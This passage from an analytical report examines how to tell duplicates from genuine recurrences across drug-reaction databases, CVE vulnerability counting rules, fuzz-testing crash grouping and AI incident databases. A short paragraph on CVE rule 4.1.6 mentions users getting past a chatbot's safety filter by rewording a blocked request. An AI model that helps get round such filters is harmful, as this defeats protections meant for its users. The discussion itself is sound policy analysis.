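Text similarity is therefore worst at separating duplicates from repeats when the events really are alike. This is a serious weakness for studying recurrence, because a recurrence should resemble the earlier event. Using a similarity cutoff to remove duplicates from a database before counting recurrences risks deleting many real recurrences.

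### Rare details count for more

Two reports are much more likely to be about the same patient if they both mention a rarely used drug and a reaction that began on the same day than if they both mention paracetamol, which many people take. *Probabilistic record linkage* gives a way to calculate this likelihood, with matches on rare details counting for more.

For each detail, an analyst compares two explanations: that the reports describe the same event, and that they describe unrelated ones. The weight of the detail is how many times more likely the observed agreement or disagreement is under the first explanation than under the second. Suppose that when two reports describe one event, the second repeats any given detail of the first 90% of the time. If one report in 10,000 names a certain drug, an unrelated report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming it too, so agreement is 0.9 × 10,000 =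 9,000 times more likely if the reports are duplicates. Here is an invented pair:

| Detail | What the two reports show | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Same, named in 1 report in 10,000 | × 9,000 |
| Date the reaction began | Same, shared by 1 report in 5,000 | × 4,500 |
| Age | Same, shared by 1 report in 80 | × 72 |
| Sex | Same, shared by 1 report in 2 | × 1.8 |
| Term for the event | Different | × 0.5 |

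The different event terms halve the evidence that the two reports are duplicates. A disagreement reduces the evidence far less if duplicates often disagree on that detail, as they do on event terms, than if they rarely do. A detail missing from either report doesn't count for or against a duplicate. Multiplied together, the weights come to about 2.6 billion.

Evidence of 2.6 billion to one is less conclusive than it sounds, because true duplicates are extremely rare among all possible pairs of drug reports. In a test on the World Health Organization's global database, the best available method found about one duplicate in every 400 million random pairs. From that starting point, the evidence brings the odds to about 7 to 1 in favor of the invented pair being a duplicate. If the drug were paracetamol, and one report in 20 named it, the first weight would be 18 instead of 9,000. The odds would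 then be about 76 to 1 against a duplicate, even though the two reports agree on the same details.

Multiplying the weights assumes the details are independent, and often they aren't. Babies usually get several vaccines at one visit, so two reports that list all the same vaccines are barely more likely to be duplicates than two that share only one. Methods used in practice have to correct for this.

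### Testing vigiMatch

The test comes from Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. They work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has searched the global database with record-linkage software called vigiMatch for more than a decade. The FDA has been developing a similar tool, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's (HHS) records of its AI projects.

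The new version of vigiMatch learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence, separately for drugs and vaccines. It also picks out dates from the narratives, because unrelated reports seldom share several exact dates.

The team trained the software on part of a collection of 946 duplicate pairs and 871 non-duplicate pairs that the centre had labelled itself. They measured *recall*, the share of known duplicates that the software finds, on outside collections. The FDA supplied 686 pairs of drug reports, 131 of them from the same 12 reviews that Janiczak and colleagues studied. Dutch, Spanish and British authorities helped to assemble about 10,000 pairs of drug reports and 325 pairs of vaccine reports. The team used half of each outside collection to develop the method and kept the other half for the final test of recall.

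Those collections contain only duplicates, so the team couldn't use them to measure how often the software flags the wrong pairs. To measure *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, the team fed random pairs of reports to each version until it had flagged 100. A doctor then judged whether those 100 pairs were duplicates.

| Version | Precision | Recall, across collections |
|---|---|---|
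| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80% to 85% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40% to 86% |
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24% to 53% |

For drugs, nearly half the pairs that the new version flagged were not duplicates. With only 100 pairs per version, chance could explain some of the improvement from 41% to 54%. The evidence on recall is stronger, because the new version found more of the known duplicates than the old one in every collection. Almost all the Dutch, Spanish and British pairs came from a field where a sender can record an earlier report's identifier, which makes duplicates easier to find. The new version also did better when the researchers hid those identifiers.

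The labels are uncertain. The supplement to an earlier draft, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025), reproduces the instructions for labelling pairs of reports. Labellers had to choose a category "as if you had to place a bet", because the reports often don't contain enough information to be sure. Two of the researchers labelled the same pairs, and their agreement scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

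The instructions also include a third category, "otherwise related". It covers two reactions in one patient, reactions in members of one family, reports linked to the same lawsuit or contaminated product, and reactions among schoolchildren vaccinated together. Many of the pairs the software wrongly flagged belonged to this category. Such pairs are worth keeping in a search for recurrences, since separate events with a common origin may well share a failure mode.

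The software missed one duplicate because one report gave the patient's age as 42 or 43 and the other as 48 or 49, although both narratives gave it as 48. It also wrongly matched reports about two baby girls whose reactions began 18 months apart, mainly because the reports shared 29 event terms, most of them diagnostic tests and their results. A person would have caught both mistakes quickly. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's user guide, *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, warns that the software predicts suspected duplicates, not confirmed ones.

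How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the reports are used for. Janiczak and colleagues think that removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in when screening millions of reports. When FDA staff assess a particular signal, they confirm duplicates by hand and combine the reports into one case.

### Mass vaccination and mass-market chatbots

A vaccination campaign produces separate reports that look like duplicates. Health workers may give one vaccine to hundreds of children of the same age on the same day, and a few dozen may develop a fever that evening. Their reports would match on vaccine, date, age and reaction. Across the whole database, each match would be good evidence of a duplicate, but within the campaign it is almost no evidence because so many children share the same details.

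The older version of vigiMatch made this mistake with whole countries, because it estimated how rare a drug or reaction was from worldwide figures. In one African country, it flagged so many pairs that removing the suspected duplicates would have cut the number of reports from 19,042 to 13,363. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. The new version uses each country's figures and would have removed only 286 reports. Six of the 15 pairs checked for that version were duplicates. Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the older version would clearly have discarded reports about many real patients.

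For example, a man and a woman in an African country had the same reaction within a day of each other after taking the same three medicines. The older version treated their reports as duplicates because the medicines and the reaction were uncommon worldwide. But in that country, about one report in six mentioned the reaction, and one in four mentioned at least one of the medicines.

The new version's 92% precision for vaccines is encouraging, but the team left out reports about COVID-19 vaccines, which came from the largest vaccination campaign of all.

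A widely used chatbot is likely to cause the same difficulty. Thousands of parents may ask one model nearly the same question in the same week, and it may give many of them nearly the same wrong answer. Two complaints about the invented chatbot could then agree on the drug, the child's age and the month, and even quote the same sentence. Those matches would be good evidence of a shared failure mode but weak evidence that both complaints are about the same child. The child's weight, the name of the hospital and the exact time of the conversation would be much more useful for establishing that.

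An analyst would also have to judge how rare a type of complaint is for *that chatbot*. Complaints about children's doses may be very rare among complaints about AI in general but make up a sixth of those about this chatbot. An analyst who used the general figure could mistake reports from five families for duplicates from one.

Personal identifiers remove much of the guesswork in matching reports. Since 2020, Norway has required people who report a drug reaction to be identifiable by a social security number or another personal identifier. Researchers used these identifiers to find 127 confirmed pairs in which a patient and a health professional had reported the same reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine, according to Uppsala Reports' *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information* (2026). In 85% of the pairs, at least half the information in the two narratives was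 complementary. Professionals more often gave details of doses and test results, while patients more often described the effect on their lives. Comparing the texts might well have missed some of these pairs, and deleting one report from each would have lost information that could help establish the cause.

Identifiers can be wrong too. Barrett and colleagues linked reports using the field that holds an earlier report's identifier, and a preliminary check suggested that only 76% of the links were correct. A personal number also identifies a patient rather than an event, so a monitor still needs dates to recognise a second reaction in the same person. The chatbot's developer could ask for a link to the conversation instead. Two complaints with the same link are probably duplicates, while a parent who got a bad dose from the chatbot in two separate conversations would send two links. The developer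 should combine duplicates rather than keep only the first, because the parent may know when the child took the medicine and only the hospital may know how much was in the child's blood.

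## When does a badly repaired software flaw count as a new one?

Removing duplicates lets a monitor count events, but it doesn't show whether two of them share a failure mode. People who catalogue software security flaws regularly face this question, and their rules cover repairs that only partly work.

Suppose a photo viewer has a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer by sending its owner an image that is too wide. The developer releases a patch that rejects wide PNG images. A month later, the attacker gets in with a wide JPEG. This could be the old flaw, which the patch only partly closed, or a new flaw in how the viewer handles JPEGs.

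The main catalogue of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw in it has an identifier, such as CVE-2014-9665, so that software companies, customers and researchers can be confident they are discussing the same one. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers. Many are software companies that handle flaws in their own products. Others include researchers, national response teams and firms that run reward schemes for finding flaws.

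A CVE entry describes a flaw, whether criminals used it against a million computers or nobody ever exploited it. The catalogue therefore lists failure modes rather than events, and its length does not indicate how much harm occurred.

### Four decisions

The current rules are the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August. A CNA that receives a report must make four decisions.

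The authority has to check that there is a vulnerability, which is roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A wide image that merely looks distorted on screen isn't one. If the product's maker accepts that a vulnerability exists, the authority should normally agree.

Whoever assigns identifiers also has to work out how many vulnerabilities the report contains. Two flaws are *independently fixable* if the maker can repair one without repairing the other, and each should then get its own identifier. A 2018 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* explained that flaws the maker could repair separately still count separately if one update repairs both. But if one error occurs only when another does, the two are a single vulnerability.

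Several products may have the same flaw. If the photo viewer and five other programs all use the same flawed image library, a single identifier covers all six. If six companies made the same mistake in code they each wrote themselves, each product should get its own identifier.

Finally, the authority checks whether the flaw already has an identifier. It should ask the person who reported the flaw whether they have also approached another authority and, if so, coordinate with that authority.

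Authorities often can't answer these questions with confidence, and the rules tell them what to do when in doubt:

| Decision | If yes | If no | If unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a vulnerability? | Continue | No identifier | Assign one |
| Could the maker fix each flaw without fixing the other? | One identifier each | One for both | One for both |
| Do the affected products share the flawed code? | One for all of them | One for each | One for each |
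| Does the flaw already have an identifier? | Use it | Assign one | Assign one (2018 version) |

If an authority can't tell whether two flaws can be fixed independently, it should treat them as one (rule 4.2.12), which risks a false match. If it can't tell whether two products share code, it should treat their flaws as separate (rule 4.2.13), which risks a missed match.

Both defaults appear in *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the engineering institute HSSEDI prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security. HSSEDI wanted to speed up counting, and expected that separate identifiers for one shared flaw would make some users waste effort on a problem they had already dealt with. But if an entry named only one of the affected products, users of the others would not know that they were vulnerable. Leaving users unaware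 seems worse than wasting their effort, which may explain why authorities split when they are unsure about shared code. Wrongly combining two flaws in one product usually does less damage, because its users can see from the entry that they need an update.

The same proposal introduced the "independently fixable" test. Until then, the CVE team grouped flaws by type, so three buffer overflows (errors in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved) in one version of a program would share one identifier. Under the new test, each could get its own identifier. HSSEDI expected the change to cut processing time by about 10%, because staff would no longer have to research the exact type of each flaw.

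Authorities must not apply changes to the counting rules retroactively, so the catalogue contains entries made under different rules. An analyst who compared the number of buffer overflows in 2015 and 2019 might find an increase that came partly from the rule change.

### Old identifier or new?

None of the four decisions settles the case of the photo viewer. Its maker blocked wide PNGs without blocking wide JPEGs, which suggests that the two were independently fixable. By that argument, almost any patch that closes one route and leaves another open would create a second vulnerability. But both kinds of image may pass through the same code, and one better repair there would have closed both routes. In that case, it seems more natural to call them one vulnerability.

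Rule 4.2.8 lets a CVE Numbering Authority decide whether the insecurity left by an incomplete fix is a new vulnerability, and whether to assign a new identifier or use an existing one. The rule sets no default or preferred answer, even when the case is clear. The wording was the same in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025).

Authorities have given flaws new identifiers after failed repairs. In 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers were exploiting, but a demonstration of the attack still worked afterward. Microsoft's second patch, released that November under a new identifier, also closed a similar route, according to Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). Other software projects have released several patches under one identifier, sometimes months apart.

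The choice can completely hide a difference between companies, or create one. Consider three invented companies over the same year:

| | Original flaws | Failed repairs | Identifier for what remains | CVE entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 20 | New | 120 |
| Company B | 100 | 20 | Old | 100 |
| Company C | 120 | 0 | None needed | 120 |

Companies A and B are equally bad at repairs, but A has 20 more entries. Companies A and C have the same number of entries, although a fifth of A's repairs failed and all of C's held. If A adopted B's practice the following year, its total would fall by 20 even though its software was no better.

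To measure recurrence, an analyst therefore has to read the history of each repair. Raw CVE counts can't measure it. Counting only the entries that describe an incomplete earlier fix doesn't work either, because A would have 20 such entries and B none. The rules help a little, since they recommend that authorities explain how identifiers and fixes relate when this would clarify an assignment.

The count can also change after publication. Authorities may merge two entries that turn out to describe one flaw, or split an entry that covers several. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, also from 2018, allowed a note that one entry "may be the same as" another when there was too little information to decide. A database of AI harms could use a similar note, so that an analyst could calculate the recurrence rate both with and without the doubtful matches.

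### Is "independently fixable" too vague?

In *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, called the definition used in the central test so vague that it is useless in practice. For example, changing a protocol used by many products might remove a flaw in it, but that may be unrealistic, and each maker may have to repair its own product.

Semgrep compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data. Each affected many products, though not every use of the protocol, and no single fix repaired either of them. Rapid Reset got one identifier for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens, each for an individual product. Anyone counting identifiers would think CONTINUATION Flood was dozens of times more common.

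The CVE Program's rules require authorities to use judgment in interpreting "independently fixable," among other matters, and recommend consulting others about unusual decisions. People who disagree with a decision can dispute it. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers for software related to the Erlang programming language, writes that the program deliberately avoids strict rules for many edge cases.

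That answer is reasonable for a catalogue that mainly exists to give people a common name for a flaw. Engineers can repair Rapid Reset whether it has one identifier or 30, as long as they know which products it affects. A stricter test could also be slower, as the old one based on types was. But the answer doesn't help people who want to use the entries as statistics, because two careful authorities could both follow the rules and still divide the same report differently.

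### How many attacks use a variant of an old flaw?

Some researchers ignore the identifiers and compare the flaws themselves. In 2019, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, began tracking *zero-days*, which are flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. Its analysts studied the cause of each one and looked for an earlier, publicly known flaw that closely resembled it. If they found one, they called the later flaw a *variant*.

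Stone found that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were variants. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 17 of 41 (41%) for 2022. Eight of those 17 resembled zero-days that attackers had already used in 2020 or 2021. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase.

The increase could also have other causes. Google suggests that analysts may have become better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them. Attackers may have turned to variants more often, or companies may have repaired flaws less thoroughly. Google thinks the increase probably has a mixture of causes.

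The team considers a patch complete only if it is *correct* and *comprehensive*. A correct patch stops all exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive one applies the repair everywhere it is needed. Companies often block only the route that an attacker or researcher used, as the maker of the photo viewer did. A complete patch can also be undone later. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, that developers repaired in 2013. A change in 2016 undid the repair, and attackers were using the flaw by 2022. Counting this as a failed repair would be misleading, because the repair worked until someone removed it.

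It isn't obvious whether one of the 2020 cases repeated an earlier failure mode. In 2014, a Project Zero researcher reported that FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, could reserve too little memory for a picture inside a font and then write past the end of that memory. The developers added a check on the picture's size. In 2020, attackers caused the same kind of overflow in the same function through a different arithmetic error, which happened before the check. Since the developers presumably meant the check to stop oversized pictures from causing an overflow, it seems fair to call the 2020 case a recurrence.

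Other cases fit less well. An Apple product resembled a Microsoft product because both companies had adapted the same Adobe code more than 20 years earlier. Microsoft repaired its version in 2015, but Apple had not repaired its own, so the Apple case did not involve a failed fix. Stone also doubts that attackers ever used another of the flaws, in the Firefox browser, although Mozilla's notice listed it as exploited. If the Apple case is not counted as a variant and the Firefox flaw is not counted as a zero-day, four of 23 zero-days were variants, or 17% instead of 25%.

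Security teams also have to establish when a fix took effect. In October 2022, the chip designer ARM released a fix for a flaw in its graphics software, which many Android phones use. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. The November attacks were not a recurrence on those phones, because the fix had not reached them.

Even a perfect list of variants would not show how often repairs fail. Google's 41% is a share of detected attacks, not of the repairs companies made. If companies had repaired 2,000 flaws in the affected products and attackers got past 17 of those repairs, fewer than 1% would have failed in this way. Attackers may also prefer variants because they can reuse earlier work, which would make variants more common among attacks than among flaws in general.

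### How often do repairs fail?

A researcher estimating a failure rate has to start with a set of repairs and follow what happened to them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) did this for 3,094 CVE entries in 682 open-source projects, whose code and change histories are public.

Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned either the CVE identifier or the code of the original patch. This search and the links already in a public vulnerability database turned up 682 entries (22%) with more than one change. For 242 of these, developers had made all the changes within 24 hours, so Li and Paxson assumed that each was one repair delivered in pieces. That left 440 entries, or 14.2% of the total.

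They then examined 50 of the 440 by hand. In 26 (52%), the first patch had not fully closed the flaw, and in 17 it had introduced a new error, including four cases with both problems. The other 11 had only harmless additions, such as tests or documentation. Taking 52% of 14.2%, they estimated that roughly 7% of security repairs were incomplete. Because they checked only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 9%.

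Incomplete repairs typically took about six months to finish, so a study that followed each patch for only a month would have missed many of the failures.

Li and Paxson think their figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Some recent patches had not had time to fail visibly. Their search could also find a second patch only if its description mentioned the first patch or the original identifier, so it would have missed one that mentioned only a new identifier. In the earlier example, this method would work well for Company B but could miss all of Company A's failures.

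Project Zero's list of failed repairs has the opposite bias, since it may miss those that kept their original identifier. The three that Stone describes from 2020 all received a second patch under a new identifier. *X.js*, the JavaScript benchmark that counts a recurrence when a new advisory appears, could also miss a failed repair that stayed under its old advisory. A thorough study would have to search for failed repairs under both old and new records.

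The 7% figure is almost a decade old and covers only open-source software, so it is no guide to how often repairs fail today. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) examined 2,626 incomplete security repairs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers still make mistakes in security repairs, even though they follow a stricter process for them than for ordinary ones. Incomplete repairs are therefore not rare oddities, but the 2,626 cases can't be compared with the 7% figure without knowing the total number of repairs they came from.

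### When crashes look alike

Both kinds of study depend on people who can read code and judge whether two flaws have the same cause. This is slow, so software testers often use automatic rules instead. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reports an older experiment showing that such rules can badly miscount flaws.

In fuzz testing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program to see which ones make it crash. Thousands of crashes may come from one flaw, so testers need a matching rule. Klees and colleagues tested two common ones on cxxfilt, a small tool for programmers:

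- **Coverage:** a crash is new if the program ran through a step that no earlier crash had included, or skipped a step that all earlier crashes had included.
- **Stack hash:** two crashes are the same if the last few functions in progress at the time were the same. This experiment used the last three.

To find out how many flaws there were, the researchers built 812 successive versions of cxxfilt and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. If an input stopped causing a crash in one version, they attributed the crash to the flaw that version repaired. They also read the relevant changes to make sure that each repaired only one flaw, and split one batch into five separate repairs. This is close to an experimental test of "independently fixable", in which two crashes come from the same flaw if the same repair stops both.

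| Matching rule | Distinct flaws, according to the rule | Overcount |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 57,044 | More than 6,300 times |
| Stack hash | 595 | 66 times |
| Repair that stopped the crash | 9 | None |

The stack hash was much better than coverage, but it split the crashes from one flaw into 362 groups, and about 16% of its groups contained crashes from more than one flaw. One flaw caused only two crashes, and both looked like crashes from other flaws. A tester who discarded apparent repeats could have lost the only evidence of that flaw.

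The choice of rule also affected whether one fuzzer seemed better than another. Under the coverage rule, one found many more distinct crashes than the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When Klees and colleagues counted actual flaws, the same fuzzer had only a slight lead, which could have been due to chance.

The tests covered only one program, so the exact overcounts may not apply to others. No repair had yet stopped a few of the crashes, and four others stopped for reasons nobody could explain. The larger limitation for studying recurrence is that the best rule works only in hindsight. A developer who sees a crash the day after releasing a patch can't yet know which future repair will stop it. But the developer can rerun the inputs that crashed the old version. If some still crash the new one, the patch was incomplete for those inputs, even if the remaining flaw receives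 a new identifier.

### AI products and duplicate requests

Under rule 4.2.3, an authority must not use the type of technology as its only reason for assigning or refusing an identifier, and the rule lists artificial intelligence as an example. A security flaw in an AI product can therefore have a CVE entry like any other flaw. The 2018 rules excluded flaws that existed only in an online service controlled by its maker, which would have ruled out flaws in many chatbots. The current rules include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. These changes could increase the number of AI entries even if AI products did not become less secure.

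Many AI product failures still fall outside the catalogue. A chatbot that recommends an adult dose for a child may do serious harm, but it normally doesn't breach anyone's security.

Rule 4.1.6 probably excludes many failed safety filters too. It recommends that authorities do not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter that recognises most but not all harmful requests to a chatbot seems to fit that description. If its developer blocks one wording of a request and users get the same harmful answer with another, this would normally add nothing to the CVE catalogue, however often it happened. A programming error that let outsiders switch the filter off might qualify as a vulnerability.

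The previous version gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. A company that had promised to block a particular attack might have fitted that exception more easily than the current ones. Both versions offer only examples, so an authority still has some discretion. But if the number of entries about failed filters falls after August 2026, the cause could be the new wording rather than better filters.

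AI may also affect the catalogue, because if many people use similar AI tools to examine the same program, they may well find the same flaw and report it separately. Google had already noticed in 2022 that different people were finding the same flaws more often, though it could not measure the rate. The 2025 rules asked authorities to check whether a person had already requested an identifier elsewhere. The 2026 rules go further and recommend reasonable steps to detect repeated requests for the same vulnerability, but they contain no figures on how common these requests are or how many come from AI tools.

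As with drug reports, a late duplicate can look like a recurrence. Someone might find the photo viewer's flaw before a complete patch is released but report it afterwards. If that report gets its own identifier, a study that relies on publication dates could count a successful repair as a failure. The authority can prevent this by recording which version of the viewer that person tested.

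## How do AI incident databases record a repeated harm?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. It could include a case of a chatbot giving a child an adult dose, which the CVE catalogue normally would not. The AIID's editors work from press articles, court filings and official notices. Anyone can submit a source, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). If five families complain privately to the developer and nobody publishes their stories, the database will have no record of their complaints.

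The current rules come from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which is dated 1 October. Editors can use six kinds of record or link:

| Record or link | What it covers | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One source document | A newspaper article about the March overdose |
| Incident ID | The editors' summary of one event or a connected series of events | The March overdose itself |
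| Issue | A danger with no known harmful event yet | A test in which the chatbot gives adult doses that nobody takes |
| Variant | A separate event with the same system and closely similar causes and harms | A second child gets an adult dose from the same chatbot |
| Related incident | A separate event with a meaningful connection that falls short of a variant | A child gets an adult dose from another company's chatbot |
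| Response | An action someone took because of the incident | The instruction that went live on 1 April |

Separating reports from incident IDs prevents duplicate reports from counting as separate incidents, and variants cover events that share a failure mode. Nothing in the table shows whether an event happened after a fix took effect, or whether the rate of harm changed.

### What makes two events variants?

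McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 because some systems repeat a failure too often for editors to write up every event. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The first misidentification of a Palestinian would be an incident, and each later one would be a variant of it. They planned to number variants under the original incident, so the second variant of incident 100 might be AIID:100.2.

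McGregor and colleagues also wanted to collect the inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could use them as safety tests. This purpose matters more for checking repairs.

The definition has changed since then:

| | 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The same | The same |
| Causes | The same | Substantially similar |
| Harms | Similar | Substantially similar |

The test for causes is now looser, which seems sensible because two parents rarely type the same question, and an editor who required identical causes would find few variants. The test for harms looks slightly stricter as written, but the guide doesn't define "substantially", and its section on variants requires only "similar" causes and harms. Two careful editors could easily disagree about the kidney patients in the dosing case if one took the cause to be the missing advice about kidneys and the other took it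 to be the chatbot's general failure to consider who the patient was.

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a variant is an event, whereas in Google's study of zero-days it is a flaw. If one flaw harms a thousand people in the same way, there could be a thousand variants in the AIID but only one in Google's list.

### Three cases

An editor with a new source first searches the database for the event by the names of people, places and systems. If the event is already on record, the editor attaches the source to that incident, even if the source adds victims or reports a lawsuit. If the event is distinct but involves the same system and similar causes and harms, the editor considers making it a variant. An event that differs meaningfully becomes a new incident, linked to the old one if useful. If the source describes no qualifying event, it may still belong in the database as an issue. Editors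 who can't tell whether an event is already on record should keep the report and ask for a review.

Two of the rules leave more room for judgment. Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to link two events as related incidents than to call one a variant of the other when the system involved in one of them is unknown or the mechanisms differ substantially. Editors may also open a new incident for an event that passes the variant test if merging the two events would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved, or an event's historical importance.

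Suppose two newspapers write about a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Both articles belong under one incident ID because they describe the same obstruction. If a regulator later investigates, its notice belongs under that ID too.

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented, and a month later a lawyer in Texas does the same with the same chatbot. These are two events, each dated by its filing. The Texas filing qualifies as a variant because it involves the same system, the lawyer again trusted the chatbot's answer, and a court again wasted time on cases that don't exist. But an editor could reasonably give it a separate incident ID, because a different firm was responsible and a different judge may impose a different penalty.

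In the last case, the lawyers admit using AI but don't name the tool. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer the developer of an undisclosed tool, so editors record the filings as two separate incidents, perhaps linked as related, even if both lawyers used the same chatbot.

| Case | Events | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two articles on one robotaxi obstruction | 1 | One incident with two reports |
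| Two courts, same chatbot | 2 | One incident and one variant, or two incidents if merging would hide something important |
| Two courts, unnamed tools | 2 | Two incidents, linked if useful |

If both lawyers later named the same chatbot, an editor could relabel the Texas filing as a variant. The number of variants would then rise even though no new harm had occurred.

### How often do editors use the label?

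There seems to be no published count of variants. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident IDs that editors added from May to July 2026. At least nine of these IDs are for separate cases of AI errors in court filings or rulings. Three of the nine titles name a tool, and each names a different one: Claude Console, Westlaw CoCounsel and ChatGPT. Judging by the titles alone, no two of the nine would pass the same-system test, though some might be variants of older incidents.

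The AIID lists two similar delivery robot crashes as separate incidents. A Serve Robotics robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter on 22 March 2026, and a Coco robot crashed into another shelter two days later. A city official might well see a repeated failure, but the crashes can't be variants in the AIID because the companies' robots are different systems.

An incident ID can also cover more than one event. A single entry covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The rules also allow editors to create one incident for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a fake video that was part of it, if each is useful to people searching the database. Counting incident IDs would therefore miss some robotaxi events and include the video twice.

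The editors know that it can be hard to decide how many incidents to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes crash reports and investigations that group accidents together without enough technical detail to tell them apart. It also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. If it counts as one, any accusations made after an attempt to fix the algorithm would be part of the same harm rather than a recurrence.

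### Variants without a fix

A variant can occur before or after a fix. Suppose the invented chatbot gives adult doses to five more children in March, before the developer adds its instruction. All five cases could be variants of the first. If the five cases happen in June instead, after the fix, they could still be variants and would also be recurrences, but the count of variants would be five in both months.

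The count can also miss real recurrences. If the developer replaces the model behind the chatbot in May, an editor may decide that the June cases involve a different system. Retrained models make this hard to judge. The product's name doesn't show whether the system is the same because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

An analyst needs the date when the fix took effect to separate recurrences from earlier events, but the AIID has no field for it. Model updates, apologies and fines all count as responses. An editor may add a dated note about a correction but doesn't have to, and the note might give only the date of the announcement.

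Other collections don't record when a system was fixed either. The OECD's public entries include details such as the harm, the industry and the people affected, but no fix date. RiskNet, a large dataset of news reports, records when an event started and ended but not when anyone repaired the system. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the fields in several databases and found start and end dates in the AIID but only a year in another collection, AIAAIC. An end date doesn't necessarily show when a system was fixed, because a harm can stop for other reasons, such as a company withdrawing the product.

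The date of the event can be uncertain too. AIID editors prefer the date of the harmful event, but if they can't establish it, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of an article. An overdose in March could therefore be dated July and look like a failure of the April fix. Allmendinger and colleagues needed dates for 1,901 incidents from three databases. For 865 of them (46%), the records lacked the date the harm began, so the researchers used the date under which the database listed the incident.

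Incident numbers don't indicate the order of events either. Incident 1577, about a lawyer's use of ChatGPT, took place 15 months before incident 1499, about Claude Console.

### How other collections group the news

The AIID is small compared with collections that rely on software:

| Collection | Size | Who or what groups the reports |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | Human editors |
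| AIAAIC | More than 4,500 reports | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | A news service and language models |
| RiskNet | 54,386 groups of reports | A trained classifier |

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers controversies, so it may include a public dispute over a system without the specific harm or near harm that the AIID requires. An analyst who combines the two collections has to check that each pair of entries describes the same kind of event before asking whether one repeats the other.

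The OECD defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its monitor also includes *hazards*, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how news articles are grouped into entries. A news service called Event Registry first clusters articles about the same event. Language models then discard clusters that don't concern an AI incident or hazard. For each remaining cluster, software finds the 10 existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another language model determines whether the new cluster belongs with any of them.

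That last step, which the OECD describes as grouping "similar events", could hide a recurrence. It carries the same risk as removing duplicate drug reports by text similarity. If the chatbot gave a second child an adult dose, the model might add the story to the first child's entry. Late coverage causes the opposite error because of the monitor's four-day window. For example, a report on a trial over the first overdose could look like a second overdose.

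The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two entries for 12 September 2026 that appear to describe the same news. One is about AI industry leaders calling for slower development, and the other is about Anthropic and OpenAI committing to it. Both are hazards, and nobody was harmed in either case. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged those that duplicated an incident in the other two databases, which left 6,129 incidents.

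The OECD gives no accuracy figure for its grouping. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall for the method used before November 2024, but those figures measure whether the software could recognise an AI incident in a sentence, not whether it could tell two incidents apart. Of the test sentences, 72% described real incidents, a far larger share than in ordinary news.

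### When one link joins everything

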